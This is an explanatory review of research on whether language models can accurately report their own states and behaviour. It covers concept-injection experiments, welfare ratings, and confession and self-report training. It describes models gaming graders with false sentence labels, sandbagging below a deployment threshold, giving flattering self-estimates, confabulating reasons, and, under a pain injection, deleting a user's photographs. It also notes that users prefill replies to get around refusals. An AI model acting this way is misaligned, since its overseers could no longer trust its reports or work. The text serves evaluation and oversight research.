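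Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than general personality questions, at least within one conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. A general personality inventory might include the item "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a task-specific question asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking, resistance to social pressure and honesty about confidence. When a model's answers remained in its context during the task, the task-specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40, within the usual range for people. The personality inventory predicted almost nothing.

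When the task was moved to a new conversation, where the model could no longer see its questionnaire answers, the relationship collapsed for social pressure but remained for honesty. A fourth task, which measured implicit bias, also showed a relationship, but in the wrong direction, as models that professed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. The separate-conversation test is the relevant one for most evaluators, because a model working for a customer doesn't have its earlier questionnaire answers in context.

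Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, left out personality and asked 12 models to predict their own rates of behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the model's actual behaviour across the evaluation's conditions.

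| What the prediction used | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction for "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
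| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, but it did produce more flattering answers. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge, though the data could not exclude a small one. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

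These results are less favourable than those of Binder and of Mayne, probably because the questions are different. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a property of one answer is present in the computation that produces it, and that training can connect a report to that property. But how often a model gives in to pressure across hundreds of situations is not present in any single computation. Unfortunately, safety evaluators usually want to know rates of this kind.

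### Numeric ratings of internal states

Some questions concern the model's present state, such as how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9. Anyone can ask them, but checking the answers requires access to the model's activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) checked such answers in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness, then removed the question and answer so that they couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They checked the ratings using a probe for each state, which they had trained by instructing the model to act in opposite ways, such as happy and sad, and comparing the activations.

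Over the ten turns, the ratings of all four states rose on average, but the probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell. Within individual turns, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from just before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state where the two were clearly related, these scores accounted for an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Probe scores from the start of the model's answer accounted for an average of 13.6%.

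Asking the question had changed the model's state. It shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an uninterrupted conversation. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as far. The ratings therefore mostly followed the state after the question and were weak evidence about the state the researchers wanted to measure.

The ratings were not arbitrary, however. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations in the direction a probe had identified, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for the right state in only 9 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the happiness probe. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of the user, and larger models' ratings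 were no more specific to the state in question.

The probes may be detecting the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this but reply that a rating that doesn't even follow the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the study used only one wording for each question. Even so, anyone who relies on such ratings would now have to show that they reflect the model's state before the question was asked.

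### Welfare interviews

Interviews about a model's welfare produce no score. Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, interviewed Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic released it in 2025. What the model said about its own consciousness changed considerably with the framing of the conversation, and simple prompting could lead it to speak either as a being with experiences or as a system without them. Eleos considered such self-reports insufficient evidence about welfare.

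An interview is still a useful record of what a model tells people who ask. Interviewers can also vary the framing of their questions to learn how far the model follows their lead. If a claim changes whenever the interviewer's apparent opinion changes, it is poor evidence of a stable internal state. Researchers can then test the model's claims outside the interview. For example, if a model says it would rather avoid a certain kind of task, they can offer it a choice of tasks.

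Anthropic has since added numeric ratings to its welfare assessments. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports at most moderate correlations between such ratings and emotion probe readings. Anthropic took the probe readings after the question, so they don't show what state the model was in before it was asked. Martorell and Bianchi also cite Tagliabue and Dung (2025), who found that answers to a welfare scale changed when they reworded the questions without altering the meaning.

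More consistent answers would not settle whether the model has experiences. Contreras's models described their own caution very consistently but were wrong about it, and he could discover this only because caution shows in behaviour. If training had taught a model one fixed way of talking about its feelings, its answers in interviews would be just as consistent whether or not it had feelings.

### What an evaluator can conclude with only an API

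Black-box access to a commercial model usually means an *API*, a service that software can send prompts to. An evaluator with only this access can first check whether a self-report is consistent by repeating the question in new conversations and varying its wording, the order of the options and the text that comes before it. An answer that changes under these variations can't support a claim about the model in general, and the evaluator still has to find out whether a consistent answer is true.

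The best way to check a model's self-report is to turn it into a prediction and test it. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, an open model, Gemma 3 27B, made errors in 26 of 30 attempts to state the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The names had caused most of the errors, and the researchers established this without an explanation from the model or access to its activations. An automated investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs roughly one or two dollars.

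To test whether a model's self-report contains information specific to that model, an evaluator can put the same question to another model, or ask the first model about AI agents in general. If those answers predict the first model's behaviour as well as its self-report does, the self-report contains no such information. Where direct measurement is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking the generic question, which is less likely to draw a flattering answer. They advise against being reassured when a model says "I would not".

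An evaluator can use these methods to check a model that denies having noticed a test. The evaluator removes the signs of a test from the prompt one at a time, rerunning the model after each removal. If the model's behaviour changes, the removed signs affected it, regardless of what the model said about them. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may be well behaved, or it may be responding to a sign that the evaluator failed to remove.

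## Experiments that plant a known internal state

Researchers usually have no ground truth for checking reports about a model's internal state, and even the probes that Martorell and Bianchi used as a standard may have measured the tone of the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the state themselves. In *concept injection*, they add the activation pattern of a known concept to a model while it runs, and ask the model whether it detects anything.

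### How an injection works

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published the first experiments of this kind online in October 2025 and released them as a paper in January 2026. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

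v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread.") − average of h("Tell me about [another word].")

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is what remains for "bread". While the model worked on a different prompt, he added this pattern to its activations at the chosen layer:

h → h + α × v(bread)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. All later layers then calculate from the altered numbers.

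In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and that they do so on only some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues through the answer. In clean runs, the model gets the same text with no injection.

The researcher therefore knows whether there was an injection and which concept it carried. Singh and colleagues accept that the test gives the model access to something an outside reader lacks, since someone who reads only the prompt can't tell an injected run from a clean one. Lindsey acknowledges that the ground truth is imperfect, because the pattern for "bread" may also represent other things in the model.

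An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, included a claim to have detected a thought, and named the right concept. The claim had to come before the concept's name, so that the model could not infer the injection from its own words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers.

### Results in Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of injections at the best layer and strength. None of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection, which is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 20% success rate, a correct report after an injection was therefore at least six or seven times as likely as a false alarm without one. A denial was weak evidence that there had been no injection, since most injections also went unreported.

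Success depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. Opus 4.1 did best when he injected at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. When the injection was weaker, the model usually denied noticing one. When it was stronger, the injected concept dominated the answer. With a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes the model denied an injection in words that the injection had clearly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

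Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported no random patterns until they were as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, and at that size it reported only 9 in 100.

Lindsey could verify only whether the model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. When he injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing, which the experiment could not check. The model may confabulate such details even in an answer that passes the test.

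The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of 50 answers showed any sign that the model had detected the injected concept.

In another experiment, he injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All nine models scored well above chance on both tasks, so the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence.

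He also asked models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" something else, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums appeared in their activations, more strongly than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text a reader would see.

### Asking whether an output was intended

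Claude API users can *prefill* a model's reply by writing its beginning. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually called it an accident, which was correct.

Next he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting some other word served as a control, and injecting "bread" after the prefilled reply did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, not only on how strange the word looked in the text.

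In this experiment, as when an evaluator asks whether a model noticed a test, the model is asked about something earlier. The results show that a model can draw on activations from an earlier turn, at least when the question comes in the same conversation. Its answer can still be wrong. Lindsey had chosen the word himself, so whenever the model claimed to have intended it, both the claim and the explanation that came with it were false.

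The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model and was ineffective at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of report, so an evaluator can't assume that a model good at one kind will be good at another.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey used the same injections while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it would normally answer no, and its rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The model might also claim detection just to mention a concept it was already inclined to talk about. When Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

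Results in other models are less clear. In 2025, Godet found that injections into the open model Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" about as much on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on whether it detected an injection. Godet also found that the model detected injections better than chance in a task with no yes-or-no answer, so the shift towards "yes" could not explain all of the results.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). If an injection worked only by pushing activations in a single "yes" direction, reversing it should push them towards "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected both the difference and its reverse. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection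 both times. A single direction explained a substantial part of detection, but it could not explain these cases.

The researchers then traced how the model arrives at its answer. They used a separately trained approximation of parts of the model to identify features, which are recurring patterns in the model's calculations. In a clean run, a group of features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, promotes the answer "no". An injection activates many weak signals in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their clean-run values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

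The model acquires this mechanism late in training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its answers reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Public snapshots of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, from each stage of training show that its false alarms fell to almost zero only after a stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Answering "no" by default prevents false alarms, but it can also hide detections. The researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that governs refusals, because training a model to deny having thoughts might suppress its reports of them. At a lower injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

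In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In its answers, the model denied that anything had been injected, even when its middle layers contained signs that it had detected the injection. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how a model could introspect. That prompt also quoted a summary of Lindsey's findings, which comes close to telling the model what a successful answer looks like.

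Naming an injected concept can be easier than detecting the injection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluators wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and the model only had to supply the word. Of two models with a different internal design, Mamba-3 ranked the correct word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. According to the paper, this does not show spontaneous detection. An injected pattern for "lightning" makes "lightning" a likely next word in any case. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found the opposite in open models, which could often tell that something was unusual but guessed common words such as "apple" when asked what it was.

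### An altered state or an odd prompt

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed another explanation for successful detections. A model might respond to anything unusual without distinguishing a change to its activations from a strange prompt. Lindsey's experiment could not rule this out, because its only unusual trials were injections.

The researchers added a condition they call "gaslight", which leaves the activations alone and puts instructions in the prompt instead, such as "You are obsessed with X." They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's own models because outsiders can't change those models' activations.

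At first, the models could answer only that someone had altered their internal state or that nothing had happened. Llama and Gemma gave few false alarms on clean runs and detected a fair share of injections, as Claude had. But they also reported an alteration in the gaslight condition. Qwen almost never reported one in any condition.

Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "internal state" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. No model could reliably distinguish manipulation of its internal state from manipulation of the text.

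This is good evidence that a report of an injected thought does not identify the thought's source, but weaker evidence that the model detects nothing internal. An instruction to be obsessed with something also changes a model's activations, so the model may have correctly detected an unusual state and misjudged its source. The models were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, which could partly explain why they failed the three-way choice.

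Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. They adopt Lindsey's criteria for introspection and argue that a model can meet them by detecting a change in its own activations. Singh and colleagues, who require a second-order process, accept that Macar's team took an important step towards finding one, but argue that the mechanism the team found could still be ordinary anomaly detection.

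An evaluator faces the same practical problem under either definition. If a model reports that something is affecting its thinking, the cause could be an intervention in its activations or a sentence in its prompt. The evaluator would have to look for the cause independently.

### Components that control whether and where

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues published a test that avoids yes-or-no questions and needs no model to judge the answers. The prompt lists ten labelled words or word fragments. The researchers inject a concept at one of these positions or at none, and the model must answer with that position's label or "none". They score only the first fragment of the answer, so the model cannot infer the injection from its own writing.

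| Model | Correct position named | "None" answered on clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. For example, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of clean runs when the labels were digits in random order. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the scores overstate how well the models would do on an arbitrary concept.

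Two controls support the result. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting its pattern, the models rarely identified its position. When they injected random patterns of the same size, accuracy fell below chance. The first control only partly answers Singh and colleagues, because an extra word in a list of unrelated words is far less odd than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

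Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible *attention heads*, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In each model, they found a group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call *gate heads*, that affects whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position the model reports.

To separate the two roles, the researchers combined outputs from different runs. For example, they gave the gate heads their outputs from a run with an injection at position 3 and the router heads their outputs from a run with an injection at position 7. Across these combinations, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their clean-run outputs, the models answered "none" much more often,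 even if the router heads still carried information about the position.

Macar's team found that switching off the attention in any one layer made little difference in Gemma 3 27B. This may be compatible with Zou's finding. Zou's task requires the model to carry information across the text from one of ten positions, which is what attention heads do. Zou and colleagues did not study the calculations within each position, where Macar's team found its gates. Zou's evidence is also limited to models of up to 12 billion parameters, each tested with one injection layer and one strength.

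They also asked why the models located some concepts better than others. The concepts that were located better produced only slightly larger changes in the gate heads, by a factor of 1.08 to 1.22 in one measure. The larger difference was in how closely those changes matched what the heads respond to, by a factor of 1.20 to 1.80. A strong internal state can therefore go unreported because the components that produce reports respond to it only weakly.

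### Injected pain

Most injected concepts have been everyday words, but welfare assessments concern states such as distress. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg identified a pattern in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected this pattern into models to test whether they would report pain.

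Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of the Qwen model further trained to stop denying that it has feelings. He injected the pattern while each model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he asked the model what had changed, with the options pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. The three models, three wordings of the question and four injection strengths made 36 conditions, each with 120 trials.

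An injection also changes what a model writes, and the model could use that text as a clue. Ferrara therefore repeated every trial with the same altered answer in the conversation but no injection. In 35 of the 36 conditions, no model named the injected pain. In the other, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials at the highest strength, compared with 3 of 120 with the text alone.

The injections were strong enough to affect behavior. In another experiment, Ferrara had Qwen2.5 32B choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. With the pain pattern, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% for a sadness pattern. The state was also still present when the model was questioned, since a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the model reported. After training, a small addition to the 7B and 8B models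 reported the right state in all 40 new tasks, so the information was available to the part of the model that writes the answer.

Ferrara also tested whether the models would report pain if the injection was still active when he asked. At about the strength used in the original pain research, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At the highest strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it judged as someone else's writing. The injection was affecting Llama's judgements about emotion in general, including those about itself.

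"Pain" may not be the best name for what Ferrara injected. When he had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions, across all the patterns he tried, contained a word for physical pain. A model might reasonably have chosen a different label, but that would not explain why Llama answered that nothing had changed in 93.6% of reports, and Qwen2.5 32B in all of them, while the injection was active at the lower strength. Ferrara also shows that the pattern responds about twice as strongly to first-person descriptions of pain as to third-person ones, which answers the objection that it merely marks pain as a topic.

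An outside reader identified the injected state better than the models did in their self-reports. Ferrara gave the altered answers to a model without an injection and presented them as someone else's writing. For the version of Qwen trained not to deny feelings, this reader identified pain in 79% of the answers written at the highest injection strength, while the same model under injection named pain in 2.2% of its reports about itself. This is the opposite of what privileged access would produce, since the outside reader had only the text.

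At the highest injection strength, Qwen2.5 7B did name fear, in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of its judgements of neutral passages. Removing the trained denials did not improve its reports of pain. Under one wording, it led Qwen to report a pattern "with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, including those with no injection. Macar's team got more true detections by removing Gemma's refusal direction, so the effect of weakening a model's denials seems to depend on the model and the method.

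### Whether larger models do better

Lindsey suggested that introspection may improve as models become more capable, because Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in most of his experiments. Among his other seven models, however, success was not closely related to capability. Their training also differed in many ways. The tests predate Sonnet 4.5, so they do not cover it or later Claude models. Macar's team found higher detection rates in Qwen3 235B than in Gemma 3 27B, but those models differ in more than size.

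*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi et al., 2026) reports the same experiment on six models that process images and text, with 4 to 35 billion parameters. Only Gemma 3 27B named injected concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for the first word that came to mind. It detected and named 35% of injected concepts when shown a blank grey image, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials. The largest model, a Qwen model, named fewer concepts when asked about injected thoughts (6%) than when asked for a word (11%). A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters reported 61% of injections but correctly named only about 3%.

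Comparisons between studies are even harder to interpret. Zou's smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, located injections about half the time, while Ferrara's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. The tasks and the selection of concepts differ too much to attribute this gap to model size. A fair test of the effect of size would need models of several sizes with the same training, and none of these studies had them.

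Outsiders can repeat most of the experiments on open models, but not Lindsey's on Claude. Macar's team, Zou and colleagues, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues have published their code, and Ferrara has released his set of pain tests.

### From injected states to natural ones

Models don't encounter injections during training, so Lindsey reasons that whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. He suspects that a set of narrow mechanisms does this, rather than a general ability to examine internal states. He proposes studying introspection as it occurs naturally.

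The mechanisms found so far respond to a mismatch between the model's state and its context. A planted thought about bread is detectable partly because nothing else in the conversation concerns bread. But if a model recognises a test because the setup looks artificial, the recognition comes from the text, so there would be little mismatch to detect. Lindsey's 20% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would report having recognised a test, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

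Detection can also fail when the model has more to process. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the blank image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures, usually naming an association such as "loyalty" for a dog. An agent's working session contains far more text than these prompts, and much of it could suppress a true report or cause a false one.

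The prefill experiment comes closest to ordinary use, since users do prefill replies, often to get around a model's refusals. Lindsey suggests that a model may check its earlier activations because this helps it detect such attempts. Opus 4.1 disowned a prefilled word without any injection. Lindsey used injection only to show that the answer depended on the model's earlier activations.

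## Training models to report on themselves

Most of the models in the injection experiments had not been trained to describe their own states. A developer could train a model to do this by rewarding accurate self-reports, much as it rewards correct answers in mathematics. The main objection is that training can only reward a report for matching whatever the trainer checks it against. A model might learn to infer the right answer from the text, or to write what the grader rewards, without drawing on the state it is supposed to describe.

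### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method that trains a model to write a second output, called a *confession*, after its answer. A system message, which is an instruction from the operator rather than the user, asks for the confession. In it, the model has to list the stated and implied instructions its answer should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

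A separate reward model scores the confession on honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for confessing. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model fooled the grader by labelling its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the real counts differed. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

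OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike its training data, designed to provoke cheating, disobedience, invented facts and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model misbehaved in half its answers, it failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, the figure is 44%. OpenAI's chart also includes false confessions, where the model reports a violation that did not happen, but OpenAI does not give an average rate for them in its post. An evaluator would need that rate to calculate how strong a confession is as evidence of misbehaviour.

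A model might learn to fool the grader of its confessions, since that grader doesn't know in advance whether the model misbehaved. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an example to show why honesty could still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the coding grader with a fake solution, so cheating earns more than trying to solve it. Even if the model could also trick the confession grader half the time, an honest confession would earn more than a false one if the grader accepted true confessions more than half the time. That is likely because the model can point to the line where it cheated.

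OpenAI tested this argument by training a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, so the grader missed more and more violations of the word limits. The same grader scored the confessions, yet by the end of training the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken a limit.

This is good evidence where misbehaviour leaves visible traces, since a grader can, for example, count words once the confession shows where to look. The argument is weaker where the transcript contains no evidence either way. If a model confessed to recognising a test, a grader could not easily check this, so a true confession would have no obvious advantage over a false one. Recognising a test also may not break any instruction, so a confession could omit it and still be complete.

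The January 2026 follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure to comply and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the missed cases the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to avoid the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but a safety evaluator would most want to know the motive.

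Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that tries to detect what influenced an answer. In many cases this monitor did worse than one given the chain of thought, though the tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, not wrongdoing. The researchers see confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary, because a confession covers only the questions someone thought to ask. As of January, they still described larger-scale confession training as a plan.

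### Questions with exact answers

Some facts about a model's internal workings can be checked without a grader's judgement. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report such facts. Geiping compares this to proprioception, the human sense of where one's limbs are, because an arm has a position whether or not its owner reports it, and other people can check the report.

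Many of his questions concern *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a layer contains many blocks of calculation, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. For example, the model might have to state which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. The answer is a number that never appears in the conversation, but anyone with the weights can compute it. Other questions concern the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words, or what it would have predicted if its calculation had stopped at an earlier layer.

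Training changes a model's weights, so it can change the right answers to questions about it. Geiping therefore took each correct answer from the same run of the model used for that training step. He first trained the models on fixed question templates and then on conversations they generated themselves. To discourage memorisation, he kept a lookup table of the most common answer for each word, layer and type of question. Questions whose correct answer matched the table counted only a tenth as much in training.

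His main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in nearly every layer. He trained one version on each of three groups of questions, with these results:

| Question about a given word | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest at this layer? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which expert came second, third and so on? | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| What share of the weight went to the top expert? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
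| What was the likeliest next word, apart from the one that followed? | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the next-word prediction, in bits? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Which word ranked first, second and so on at an earlier layer? | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| At which layer did the final prediction settle? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A version trained only on the first question reached 70.5%. It was right 62.5% of the time when the lookup table was wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles which word. But the model barely beat the table at reporting the layer where its prediction settled, and Geiping concludes that it could not learn to report the top expert's share of the weight. Models from three other families also learned to report their top expert, with varying accuracy.

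The training made the models worse at some other tasks. The version trained on predictions at earlier layers fell from 68.5% to 39.0% on a set of trivia questions, and the version trained on routing fell from 88.8% to 77.8% on a mathematics test. Geiping attributes such losses to insufficient tuning and finds that the models mostly keep their general abilities.

### Whether another model could give the same report

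A lookup table is a weak stand-in for an outsider because it ignores the rest of the sentence. A second language model trained on the same questions could use all of the text, and would probably do much better than 14.1% at predicting another model's likely next words, since every language model learns to predict words. Expert numbers should be harder to predict, but an outsider might still learn what sort of text each expert handles.

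In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained Qwen and, for comparison, other models to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. After training, Qwen was exactly right about itself in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9% and said that the hint had made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half.

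In another task, Qwen and Llama predicted what Qwen would output if someone replaced some of its activations with those from a different prompt. Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. These comparisons suggest that Qwen has privileged access to its own internals, but other differences between the two models could also explain Qwen's higher accuracy.

In Li and colleagues' remaining task, models described what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model the pattern as an input, much as they would with a separate decoder. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the pattern would be active, with 100 as a perfect score. All the models had trained on descriptions of single features, but a harder test used whole sets of activations.

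| Model writing the description | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, describing itself | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the training, best of five attempts | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the smaller model's | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.1 |

The previous version of Llama described the newer one about as well as the newer one described itself. Li both trained models and compared close relatives, a combination missing from Binder's and Song's experiments. The result suggests that having similar activations helps on this task, rather than being the same model. The researchers also link the quality of a description to this similarity, although they treat the overall pattern as evidence of privileged access. They had no close relative of Qwen in the hint task, so similar activations may also explain part of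 Qwen's 25-point lead there.

This matters less to an evaluator who only wants an accurate description. A sibling model that describes the model under test equally well is even useful, because it provides a check that doesn't depend on that model. Labelling costs need not be prohibitive, since Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores for describing itself with 0.8% of the training features.

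Confessions have not had a comparable test. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess better because it can draw on the activations behind its answer, but they have not yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. If it does not, another model could write the confession just as well by reviewing the transcript.

### Whether the report follows the state

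A second way to test a trained report is to change the state it describes and check whether the report changes too. Zou and colleagues could do this cleanly because their injections left the visible text unchanged. Ordinary training provides a less clean version of the test, because the model's behaviour drifts.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this drift to separate what a model does from what its trainer rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B to explain how parts of a prompt affected its answers, but based all the explanations they treated as correct on the model as it was before training. A second training objective kept the model's behaviour close to the original without freezing it. After training, the model sometimes behaved differently from the original, so in those cases the rewarded explanation was no longer true.

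In those cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct in online stories, and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. If the model had been imitating its training labels, its explanations would have mostly matched its old behaviour instead. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that the new behaviour was easier for any outside model to predict. Without the second objective, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

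Guo and colleagues then moved activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across the locations they tried, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second objective. Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation contains the original question, and the researchers changed the activations for that shared text. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than the 0.89 alone.

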